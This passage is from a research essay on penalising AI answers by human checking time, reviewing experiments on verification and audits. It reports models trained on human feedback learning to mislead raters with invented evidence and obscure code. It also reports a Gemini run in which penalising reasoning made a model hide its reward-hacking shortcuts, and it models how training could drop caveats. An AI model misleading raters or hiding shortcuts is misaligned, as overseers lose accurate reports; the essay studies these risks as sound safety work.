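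An older study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), compared explanations by ChatGPT with ten retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs. Each condition had 16 people, who each judged 20 claims with no time limit. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to each judge 15 AI answers about articles on threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had asked the model for plausible errors. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and another saw an AI explanation of the answer.

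| Study and support | Time per verdict | Correct verdicts when the AI was right | Correct verdicts when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues: no highlights | 62 s | 79% | 72% |
| Nguyen and colleagues: highlights | 47 s | 84% | 55% |
| Si and colleagues: passages | 152 s | 79% | 54% |
| Si and colleagues: AI explanation | 61 s | 87% | 35% |
| Irons and colleagues: full article | 46 s | 91% | 74% |
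| Irons and colleagues: passages | 33 s | 84% | 81% |
| Irons and colleagues: AI explanation | 25 s | 98% | 40% |

The last two percentages for each group in the study by Irons and colleagues can be calculated from the acceptance rates and overall accuracy they report. In each study, the fastest kind of support gave the best results when the AI was right and the worst when it was wrong. Highlights cut checking time by nearly 25%, but false acceptances rose from 28% to 45%. When ChatGPT's explanations were wrong, people did worse than the 49% they achieved with no help.

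Averages can hide this damage. Overall accuracy in the study by Si and colleagues was 74% with explanations and 73% with passages, so a developer would see checking become a minute and a half faster with no apparent loss of accuracy. At λ = 0.10, that saving is worth 0.15 points per claim. Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights should still improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. On their figures, this is true when more than about 75% of responses are right. But the calculation treats accepting a wrong response as no worse than rejecting a right one, and a training charge on observed time would also reward the model for adding highlights to wrong responses.

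Checking can get faster without becoming less accurate. In the study by Irons and colleagues, retrieved passages saved time compared with the full article without making people worse at catching wrong answers. The links from basketball summaries to match statistics, described earlier, also saved time without changing how well people detected errors. This is probably because passages and links help a person find the evidence, while an explanation also suggests the verdict.

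A Google DeepMind experiment supports this. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave raters different parts of an AI fact-checker's output for 280 sentences on which it was unsure. With only search results and quotations, raters were right 79.3% of the time when the fact-checker's own verdict was right (71.3% unaided) and 64.0% of the time when it was wrong (61.5% unaided). Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to about 85% when its verdict was right, but when its verdict was wrong, accuracy fell significantly below the unaided level.

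Explanations can also draw people away from available evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which all 208 participants could open the documents behind an AI verdict. They used the documents less often when they also saw an explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed flawed. Si and colleagues showed people passages and explanations together. Checking took 2.7 minutes per claim, and people were still right only 43% of the time when the explanation was wrong.

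However, persuasive support doesn't always make checking faster. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict incomes or exam results with AI help. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, without improving their accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations slowed people down, even though the timer started only after the explanation had finished appearing.

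### Time pressure and training on human verdicts

Raters who have too little time to check an output properly must either guess or trust it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology assessments, an index of reliance on AI advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when 28 participants worked under time pressure. The effect is modest, and relying more on advice does no harm when the advice is right.

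*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes this worse. Unlike the sneaky provers in the previous section, the models were not instructed to deceive. In one task, they answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers, and a model fitted to human judgements determined the reward. In the other, they wrote programs and were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot had mostly relied on simple tests.

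Raters had three minutes to judge each answer to a story question and ten to judge each program. Training the models barely improved correctness, but raters accepted more of the wrong outputs. For story questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. For programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests that raters wrote.

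The raters did not speed up. They used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after training, and their average time on programs rose from 540 to 558 seconds. At λ = 0.10, a charge on observed time would have stayed the same for the stories and risen by only 0.03 points for the programs, even though false acceptances rose substantially.

The cause of that rise is seriously disputed. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, argues that much of it may come from major bugs in the training setup. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the answering model was given only about the first 480 during training, which was usually too little to find the answer. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues gave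 both models the full story and used a newer answering model, accuracy rose along with the reward.

They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human tests. Wen and colleagues replied that cutting off long texts is common in training, and that withholding the story imitates raters who have no time to read it. The false acceptances they measured are still evidence that such outputs can mislead people, but only weak evidence that ordinary training produces such outputs, because a well-built system would let the model read the story.

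The disputed setup does resemble a checking charge that uses hasty verdicts, because a reward model that isn't given the story is much like a rater who approves answer C without opening the report. If a charge favours short checks, developers would be deliberately creating a condition that the critics regard as a bug.

### Counting time only for right verdicts

A developer could discard the times of raters who reach the wrong verdict. For answer C, this removes the fifteen-second approvals and keeps the times of the raters who found the fault. If nobody finds it, no times remain, and the developer should use a long default time, because treating the missing time as zero would give the most misleading outputs the lowest charge.

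This safeguard fails when an answer is right but poorly supported. Suppose the summary in answer C were true but still came with only a link to the long report. A rater who approved it in fifteen seconds would be right by luck, and at λ = 0.10 the charge would be 0.025 instead of 0.60. The model could then learn to omit good support whenever it was likely to be right.

The problem occurred in the study by Irons and colleagues. They counted only the times for right verdicts, and AI explanations were still fastest. About 85% of the right verdicts in that group were approvals of right answers, so the average mostly measured how quickly people agreed. Counting only right verdicts also requires a known answer for every output that raters time, which takes a lot of work to establish for questions like the one about bus lanes.

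Paying raters for correct verdicts may make them more careful. In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), payment made people more likely to override AI advice, which improved their accuracy. It also made them more willing to withhold judgement, though still less willing than people who had received no advice. Raters should be able to withhold judgement, because otherwise those who can't settle a question will record a guess.

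### Planting known errors

Planted errors can show whether support that speeds up checking has also made raters less careful. A developer might require raters to catch at least 70% of planted errors before using their times to estimate C. In the highlighting study, people caught 72% of wrong responses without highlights and 55% with them, so a developer who applied the same threshold to those responses would use only the times recorded without highlights.

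Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend testing annotators with a few tens to a hundred items that have known, clear answers and look like ordinary work. In an experiment with 90 annotators, these items separated careful from careless people better than obvious tests such as "Please select the first option".

With 50 planted errors and a true detection rate of 80%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. At six minutes per check, checking them takes each rater five hours. A developer can pool results across raters so that each one checks fewer planted errors, but then cannot tell precisely which raters are careless.

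The share of test items with planted errors also affects how people check. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people miss more targets when targets are rare and raise more false alarms when targets are common. If half of the test items contain an error but only one in twenty ordinary outputs does, raters will probably catch a larger share of the errors in the test than in their ordinary work. The test set should therefore have about the same share of faulty items as the real outputs, even though this requires many correct items for each faulty one.

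Planted errors may also be the wrong kind. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in research papers, and acknowledges that these may not resemble real mistakes. All the AI reviewers struggled with errors of omission. People may have different weaknesses, but a developer who plants only altered numbers would not learn whether raters notice that a report supports just a small part of answer C.

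### Charging for a trained checker's time

The developer can charge for the time a trained checker needs to reach a well-founded verdict, rather than the time ordinary raters spend before they stop. This corrects the time charged to answer C, which is enough to keep answer B ahead even if ordinary raters still overestimate C's value.

These checks take more labour, since a six-minute check is 24 times as long as a fifteen-second approval. Timing 200 answers like C would take 20 hours, so most developers would use the checks only to fit an estimator. Developers also need to test the checkers with planted errors, because a persuasive explanation can mislead even trained people.

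The support that helps a checker changes with experience. Jain and colleagues ran a later round with a more experienced pool of raters, whose unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. A developer who measures checking effort with experienced checkers may therefore misjudge which support would help a newcomer. If the outputs are for the general public, the checkers should know how to check but have no special knowledge of the subject.

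### Auditing approvals at random

An audit is cheaper because it applies a sound check to only some approvals. Suppose the developer audits a share q of quick approvals and replaces the score of each audited answer with the result of the sound check. At λ = 0.10, answer C scores 0.825 without an audit and −0.30 with one, so its average score is:

0.825 × (1 − q) − 0.30 × q = 0.825 − 1.125q

B scores 0.70 with or without an audit. B and C tie when the audit rate q is 0.125 / 1.125, or about 11%, and any higher rate puts B ahead. At λ = 0.30, the rate must exceed 0.475 / 2.275, or about 21%, for B to lead, because the charge gives C a larger lead to begin with. If the auditor missed C's fault one time in five, the required rate at λ = 0.10 would rise only to about 12%, since the audit would still record the six minutes.

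For example, suppose raters spend 475 minutes quickly approving 1,000 answers, 900 like A and 100 like C. A 15% audit would cover about 135 answers like A, at half a minute each, and 15 like C, at six minutes each. That adds about 158 minutes, or a third. Honest quotations are quick to audit, so auditing takes less time as the model stops producing answers like C.

This calculation assumes that training responds to average scores. GRPO rescales scores within each group, which weakens the effect of rare audits. Suppose a group has four answers like B and four like C. With a 15% audit rate, there is a 52% chance that none of the C answers is audited, in which case each is one standard deviation above the group's average. If one is audited, it falls 2.6 standard deviations below the average, but the other three stay above it. Averaged over all possible outcomes, training would still favour C.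 Developers should therefore use audit results to train a reward model, which can learn a lower score for all answers like C.

Audits can also discourage raters from approving too quickly. If a rater earns a fixed fee per answer and values their time at $30 an hour, approving C in 15 seconds instead of checking it for six minutes saves time worth about $2.88. If the rater loses a $20 bonus when an audit finds a false acceptance, the audit rate has to exceed about 14% for checking to be worth the rater's time.

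*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that, for a range of schemes that pay raters for agreeing with one another, combining the scheme with audits requires at least as many audits as using audits alone. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) argues that the theorem covers only schemes that pay raters more when they all make no effort. Better schemes may therefore exist, but rewarding agreement is risky when a fluent answer can mislead every rater in the same way.

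Auditing only quick approvals would also have missed most of the false acceptances that Wen and colleagues measured, because their raters worked as long as before or slightly longer. Developers should also audit a random share of slow approvals, though those audits will probably take longer.

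## What the charge does to the content of answers

A checking charge changes what answers contain, even if C is measured correctly and raters judge every answer soundly. Each claim takes time to verify, so a model can lower C either by supporting its claims more clearly or by making fewer of them.

### Four ways to shorten a check

Answer B about the bus lanes combined three sources and concluded that bus journeys became shorter and car journeys slightly longer. Suppose it also contained a warning that the traffic count covered only one week, and cited a newspaper article that repeated the town's figures. A model could make this answer quicker to check in four ways.

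| Change | What the answer loses | Whether developers should want it |
|---|---|---|
| Less surplus evidence | The newspaper article | Yes |
| Quotation in place of synthesis | The conclusion, leaving only quotations from the three sources | Only if readers can easily draw the conclusion themselves |
| Omission of a true claim that is costly to check | The finding about cars | Only if the claim is worth less than its charge |
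| Omission of a caveat | The warning about the traffic count | No, if it affects how far people should rely on the answer |

Leaving out a claim that adds v points of value and takes c minutes to check raises the score when:

λc > v

The findings that B adds to A are worth 0.30 points and take 1.5 minutes to check. A and B therefore tie at λ = 0.20 points per minute, and the model should omit the extra findings only when λ is higher than that.

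This rule works only if the score falls by the full 0.30 when an answer leaves out the findings. If raters notice the omission one time in three, the average score falls by only 0.10, and leaving them out increases the reward once λ exceeds 0.10 / 1.5, or about 0.07. At λ = 0.10, training would then favour A even though B is the better answer.

### What people gain and lose from quotation

The Stanford study by Worledge and colleagues (November 2024) measured how much longer people take to check an answer that departs from its sources' wording. Thirty-one annotators judged seven systems' answers to 480 questions. Some questions were ordinary Google searches, and others called for an explanation suited to a third-grader, facts from several sources, or medical advice.

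Worledge and colleagues built five of the systems to depart from quotation by increasing degrees:

- **Extractive:** a list of source passages, each about 1,000 characters long.
- **Quoted:** word-for-word quotations joined by a few linking words.
- **Paraphrased:** the same information in different words, with nothing added or removed.
- **Entailed:** a condensed answer that may draw conclusions, but only ones that follow from the cited quotations.
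- **Abstractive:** an answer that may also add claims without a source.

GPT-4 wrote the quoted answers and then rewrote them in the three freer styles, so differences between these styles come mostly from the writing rather than the sources. In the sixth system, GPT-4 answered without sources and a search tool added citations afterwards. The seventh was Google's Gemini as it worked in August and September 2024.

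Answers took longer to verify the further they moved from quotation. Paraphrased sentences took over 40% longer than quoted ones, though both were meant to give the same information, and GPT-4 sentences with added citations took about three times as long as quoted ones. A reader checking a quotation only has to make sure that it keeps its original meaning in context, but for a reworded sentence they also have to compare its meaning with the source's.

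Paraphrased answers were slightly longer than quoted ones, while the other freer answers were shorter. All except Gemini's had more citations per cited sentence.

| System | Words per answer | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 |
| Abstractive | 38 | 1.75 |
| GPT-4 with added citations | 34 | 3.14 |
| Gemini | 48 | 1.00 |

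Gemini's sentences took longer to check than the entailed system's, even though they had fewer citations, so the number of citations can't explain all the difference.

Perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200% from the extractive answers to the freest ones. Annotators rated answers from 1 to 3, so a 200% rise in the raw average would mean a move from 1 to 3, and the figure probably refers to a rescaled rating. It is safer to treat the gain as large than to rely on the exact percentage. Some of the gain may also reflect fluent writing, since annotators might not have known whether an answer was correct.

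The answers furthest from quotation also had the weakest support. Citations fully supported only 43.4% of sentences from GPT-4 with added citations and 15.0% of sentences from Gemini. A charge that moved these two systems towards quotation would have improved their support and reduced the time spent on verification.

Such a charge could remove the direct answer to a question. For example, one question asked whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, came from the same country. The quoted answer gave four quotations that named the directors and described one as Argentine and the other as British. The paraphrased answer reworded these facts. Only the entailed answer began with "No" and gave the two nationalities as the reason. The quotations are quicker to check sentence by sentence, but the reader has to infer the "No", and C doesn't include that effort.

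Whether a charge would favour quotations depends on what it covers. Suppose an answer could use either four quoted sentences that take 10 seconds each to check or a single entailed sentence that takes 25. A charge on the average time per sentence would favour the quotations, at 10 seconds against 25. A charge on the whole answer would favour the entailed sentence, at 25 seconds against 40. Developers who want synthesis should therefore charge for the whole answer.

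Worledge and colleagues also examined quoted answers that had received less than the top mark for usefulness, between 25 and 40 for each kind of question. On questions that needed several sources, 53% of these answers gave the premises without the conclusion. On questions for a third-grader, 72% had an unsuitable style, with words such as "bicameral". On medical questions, 80% were too long. One person asked how often to check their blood sugar and got nine quotations, several about how to use a meter. The entailed version received the top mark on 90% of the questions where the quoted answer had not.

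Quotations can mislead too. One answer about property rights in India quoted a sentence that was an option in a multiple-choice quiz. But such cases were rare, with only 3 of 1,383 sampled citations in quoted answers failing to support any claim in their sentence, compared with 23 of 998 in entailed answers.

Worledge and colleagues recommend different styles for different uses. Lawyers searching case documents need exact passages and write the argument themselves, so quotation suits them. A patient reading a simplified medical record needs both new wording and reliable support, which no style in the study fully provided. Support matters little for brainstorming. A developer could apply this advice by setting a high λ for document search and a low one for explanations.

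This study compared existing models that followed different instructions, and none was trained on a checking charge. The results therefore show which trade-offs a model trained that way would face, but not which answers that model would learn to give. The models are also two years old. Current ones may produce better-supported synthesis, but people still have to compare reworded claims with their sources.

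### Rewarding the part of a job that can be measured

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) examines jobs in which an employer can measure only some parts of the work well. For example, teachers paid according to test scores have a reason to spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

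In a simple version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker cares only about total effort and is willing to do a certain amount without a bonus. Under a fixed wage, the worker doesn't mind how that effort is divided and can divide it as the employer wishes. A bonus for one task makes an hour on it worth more to the worker than an hour on anything else, so the worker moves all their effort to that task. If the other task is essential and the employer can't measure it, the best bonus is zero. This can explain why employers sometimes pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output.

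Under a checking charge, checking time is measured, but completeness is measured poorly. Although a model has no working hours to divide between the two, they conflict at least as directly as a worker's tasks do, because almost every extra claim adds to the checking time. The theory suggests lowering λ when raters can't tell whether an answer is complete.

However, lowering λ may not be enough. If raters value an answer equally with or without a caveat, the two versions may differ only in checking time, and GRPO's rescaling then cancels λ, as described earlier. To keep the caveat, the developer has to exempt it from the charge or measure its value separately.

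### Flaws that nobody notices

How serious this is depends on how often raters notice what an answer lacks. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, is pessimistic. He argues that if he researched any ordinary thing in his house in depth, such as a keyboard, a water bottle or a refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. But he didn't know to look for the flaw when he bought the product, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. He expects the same when people delegate research to AI systems, because they often don't know what to look for.

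Wentworth contrasts this with the view that verification is generally easy, which he attributes to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Some readers object that the relevant claim is only that checking something is easier than producing something equally good. They argue that a refrigerator with a hidden flaw is still far easier to buy than to build. One commenter adds that when they research popular products, they mostly find clever features they had not noticed. Another points out that a buyer has little time for each decision, so a choice is not a failure just because a much longer investigation would find possible improvements.

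Wentworth replies with cases where checking is inherently hard. If a contractor delivers a large piece of code, stating precisely what the code should do can take as much work as writing it. Another commenter distinguishes outputs that leave a reviewer unsure from outputs that the reviewer wrongly feels sure about. The reviewer can reject the first kind or ask for an explanation, so the danger comes from the second.

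Wentworth's examples from his house are impressions rather than measurements, and he concedes that testing his view would take a lot of resources. But both positions can hold for a checking charge. Confirming the sentence quoted in answer A is much easier than researching the bus lanes. Noticing that A omits the effect on cars is harder, because the rater has to know that the effect exists, and finding out means redoing part of the research. A rater who checks only A may also feel sure of the verdict, since everything in A is correct.

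The omission is easy to spot when the rater sees A next to B. Comparing answers therefore protects content unless training has removed it from every answer in the group.

### When leaving something out helps the reader

There is also an argument for omission, because people may learn more from an answer that contains less. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022), in *Optimal Attention Management*, model a teacher preparing a student for an exam. The correct answer to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student can give any number a from −1 to 1, and the mark is:

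mark = 4 − (a − correct answer)²

The teacher wants the highest average mark. The student also dislikes the effort of learning, which lowers the student's utility by κ times the squared distance between the student's beliefs before and after learning. For example, going from equal probabilities of 1/3 to certainty is a squared distance of 2/3, so it lowers utility by 0.67κ. The student may ignore some or all of the teacher's information.

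Suppose the three answers are equally common. When κ is 0.5 or less, the teacher should reveal everything, and the student learns all of it. Above 0.5, a student who has access to everything learns only whether each question leans true or false, and always answers 2/3 or −2/3. The student loses 1/9 of a point on true and false questions and 4/9 on uncertain ones, so the average mark is 3.78.

At κ = 0.685, the teacher can do better by labelling one in eight of the true questions and one in eight of the false ones as uncertain. The "uncertain" label is then right only 80% of the time. Learning this label changes the student's beliefs less, so it takes less effort, but the best response to it is still 0. The student now pays attention to all three labels and loses a point only on the mislabelled questions, which make up one in twelve of all questions. The average mark rises to 3.92.

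| Cost of attention (κ) | The teacher's best policy | Average mark | Average mark if the teacher reveals everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | Reveal everything | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.685 | Label some true and false questions as uncertain | 3.92 | 3.78 |
| 1.0 | Label every uncertain question as false | 3.83 | 3.78 |
| Above 2 | None helps, because the student learns nothing | 3.33 | 3.33 |

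At κ = 1.0, the student could learn equally well from a teacher who labels every uncertain question as true. When κ is between 1.5 and 2, the best policy is to split the uncertain questions between the two labels.

This shows that even a well-meaning sender can have a reason to withhold information. But the model's assumptions limit what it can justify for AI answers. The student knows the teacher's rule and so knows that "uncertain" is sometimes wrong, whereas a reader doesn't know which caveats a trained model has learned to omit. The result also requires more than one issue to learn about, because Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) prove in *Attention Management* that full information is always best with a single issue.

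The teacher also cares only about the mark, not the student's effort. If the teacher gave that effort the same weight as the student does, revealing everything would be best, because the student could skip whatever wasn't worth learning. A checking charge does count effort, so when readers can choose what to read, a developer may do better to keep the extra detail in an optional part of the answer than to train the model to delete it. This works only if people feel free to skip that part, which the reviewers in Meta's first trial did not.

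Other models lead to different conclusions about what to leave out. UCLA Economics' *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* summarises one in which a sender who wants what is best for the reader gives only a plain recommendation in extreme cases, where the right action is clear but the stakes are highest. The sender gives full information about the cases in between, so that readers concentrate on those. For an AI answer, this would mean leaving out detail where a mistake does the most harm, which is safe only if the recommendation is reliable.

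A model trained on approval may also resemble an advertiser more than the teacher. Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, studies a sender who wants a "yes" whatever the facts are. Under fairly general conditions, the sender's best strategy is to reveal bad news exactly and combine all sufficiently good news into one message. Readers then can't distinguish a good case from an excellent one. When paying attention takes a little effort, this sender may reveal more than when it takes none, because the message has to be worth reading. The effect of scarce attention on content thus depends on the sender's goal, which for a trained model depends on how well V measures what readers need.

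### Penalising disclosure instead of the fault

A charge especially discourages caveats. Warning that the traffic count covered only one week lowers the score by 0.05 points at λ = 0.10 if the warning takes half a minute to check. Leaving it out avoids that loss and makes the answer look more certain, even though the evidence is the same.

Penalizing what a model discloses can lead it to disclose less. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, tricks that earn reward without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. References to shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

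*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. If shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of which went unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of which went unmentioned. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which makes it more likely that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

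A charge on caveats could work in the same way, because the model can avoid it by not mentioning a limitation that still exists. The comparison with Google's run is limited, though, because Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, while a checking charge applies to every claim that takes time to verify. Google's penalty also affected the model's reasoning, whereas a caveat is part of the answer, where a rater may value it.

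A caveat can reduce the time a sound check needs. Suppose an answer hides a limitation that a careful checker needs 3 minutes to discover. At λ = 0.10, that adds 0.30 to the charge, whereas stating the limitation and linking to the relevant page adds only 0.05. Disclosure therefore lowers the charge by 0.25 points if C includes the time needed to find hidden limitations. If the developer instead uses observed checking time, raters who never look for the limitation add nothing to the charge, so the model is charged less for hiding it than for stating it. An estimator fitted to checks that missed such limitations creates the same incentive.

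### Testing the remedies

Developers can try to protect content by changing the score. The table applies three such changes to answers A and B at λ = 0.30, where the plain charge favours the narrower answer A. The figures are illustrative and don't come from training runs.

| Scoring method | Answer A | Answer B | How a model could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain charge | 0.45 | 0.30 | Omit claims that are costly to check |
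| Added score for completeness, with a weight of 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Cover only the points on the list |
| Charge on the average time per claim | 0.45 | 0.60 | Add trivial claims |
| Free allowance of 2 minutes | 0.60 | 0.90 | Fill the allowance with surplus evidence |

For the completeness score, a specialist who hasn't yet seen any of the model's answers lists the points that a good answer should cover. Suppose the list has four points: the main bus route, other bus routes, cars and the limits of the data. Answer A covers one point, so it gains 0.10, and answer B, without its caveat, covers three, so it gains 0.30.

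Adding the caveat to B would gain another 0.10, but its half-minute check would add a charge of 0.15 at λ = 0.30, so the model would still leave it out. Developers should give important caveats a weight larger than their expected charge, or exempt them from the charge.

Writing a list for every question would take a lot of specialist time. It would take less time to collect the claims from several answers to the same question, including some by the original model, and have raters confirm which are true and useful. The original model's answers help because they may contain claims that the trained model has stopped making. A list can also lead to padding, as in the security-policy experiment, where rewarding a model for finding relevant facts led it to cite too many. The completeness score should therefore credit each listed point only once.

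A charge per claim treats long answers more fairly. B's two claims take an average of 1 minute each to check, so A and B now tie at λ = 0.60 instead of 0.20. But the model can lower this charge by adding trivial facts. If it adds five that take 6 seconds each to check, the whole check lengthens from 2 minutes to 2.5, yet the average per claim falls from 1 minute to about 0.36, and the charge falls from 0.30 to 0.11. This method also favours the four film quotations over the single sentence that answers the question. Dividing the checking time by the number of listed points that the answer establishes would remove the reward for trivial facts, but then the developer needs the list anyway.

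An allowance that reflects the difficulty of the question protects content more simply. The developer could ask a specialist to write a good answer and set the allowance to the time needed to check it properly. For the bus-lane question, that might be 2 minutes, so B would incur no charge. If the newspaper article takes another half-minute to check, including it adds a charge of 0.15. With a 3-minute allowance, the article would add no charge, and the model would no longer be discouraged from including surplus evidence. An allowance also doesn't reward the model for including a caveat, so it works best alongside the completeness score.

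The rewriting step described earlier can also protect content, provided that its judge notices missing claims and caveats.

Whichever method they choose, developers should compare the original and trained models' answers to the same questions, none of which were used in training. Reviewers who don't know which model wrote which answer would list the claims that appear in only one of the two answers, and sort the missing content into the four kinds: surplus evidence, synthesis, claims that take a lot of effort to verify, and caveats. They could also count how often each model gives premises without a conclusion, which Worledge and colleagues found to be a common weakness of quotation.

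The comparison needs a third model that received the same training with λ set to zero. Training can change content even without the charge, so a developer who lacks this model might blame the charge for losses that would have occurred anyway. Google's comparison run served a similar purpose.

Suppose 60% of answers from the model trained without a charge include an important caveat, compared with 45% from the model trained with one. With 200 questions, the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Reviewing all three answers to each question would take 50 hours at 15 minutes per question. If the reviewers find that caveats have disappeared, the developer can exempt caveats from the charge and retrain. The charge is working as intended if the answers have lost only surplus evidence.

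This comparison can't reveal content that all the models left out. For some of the questions, specialists should therefore write their own answers from the sources, with no limit on length or checking time, and reviewers should also compare the models' answers with these.
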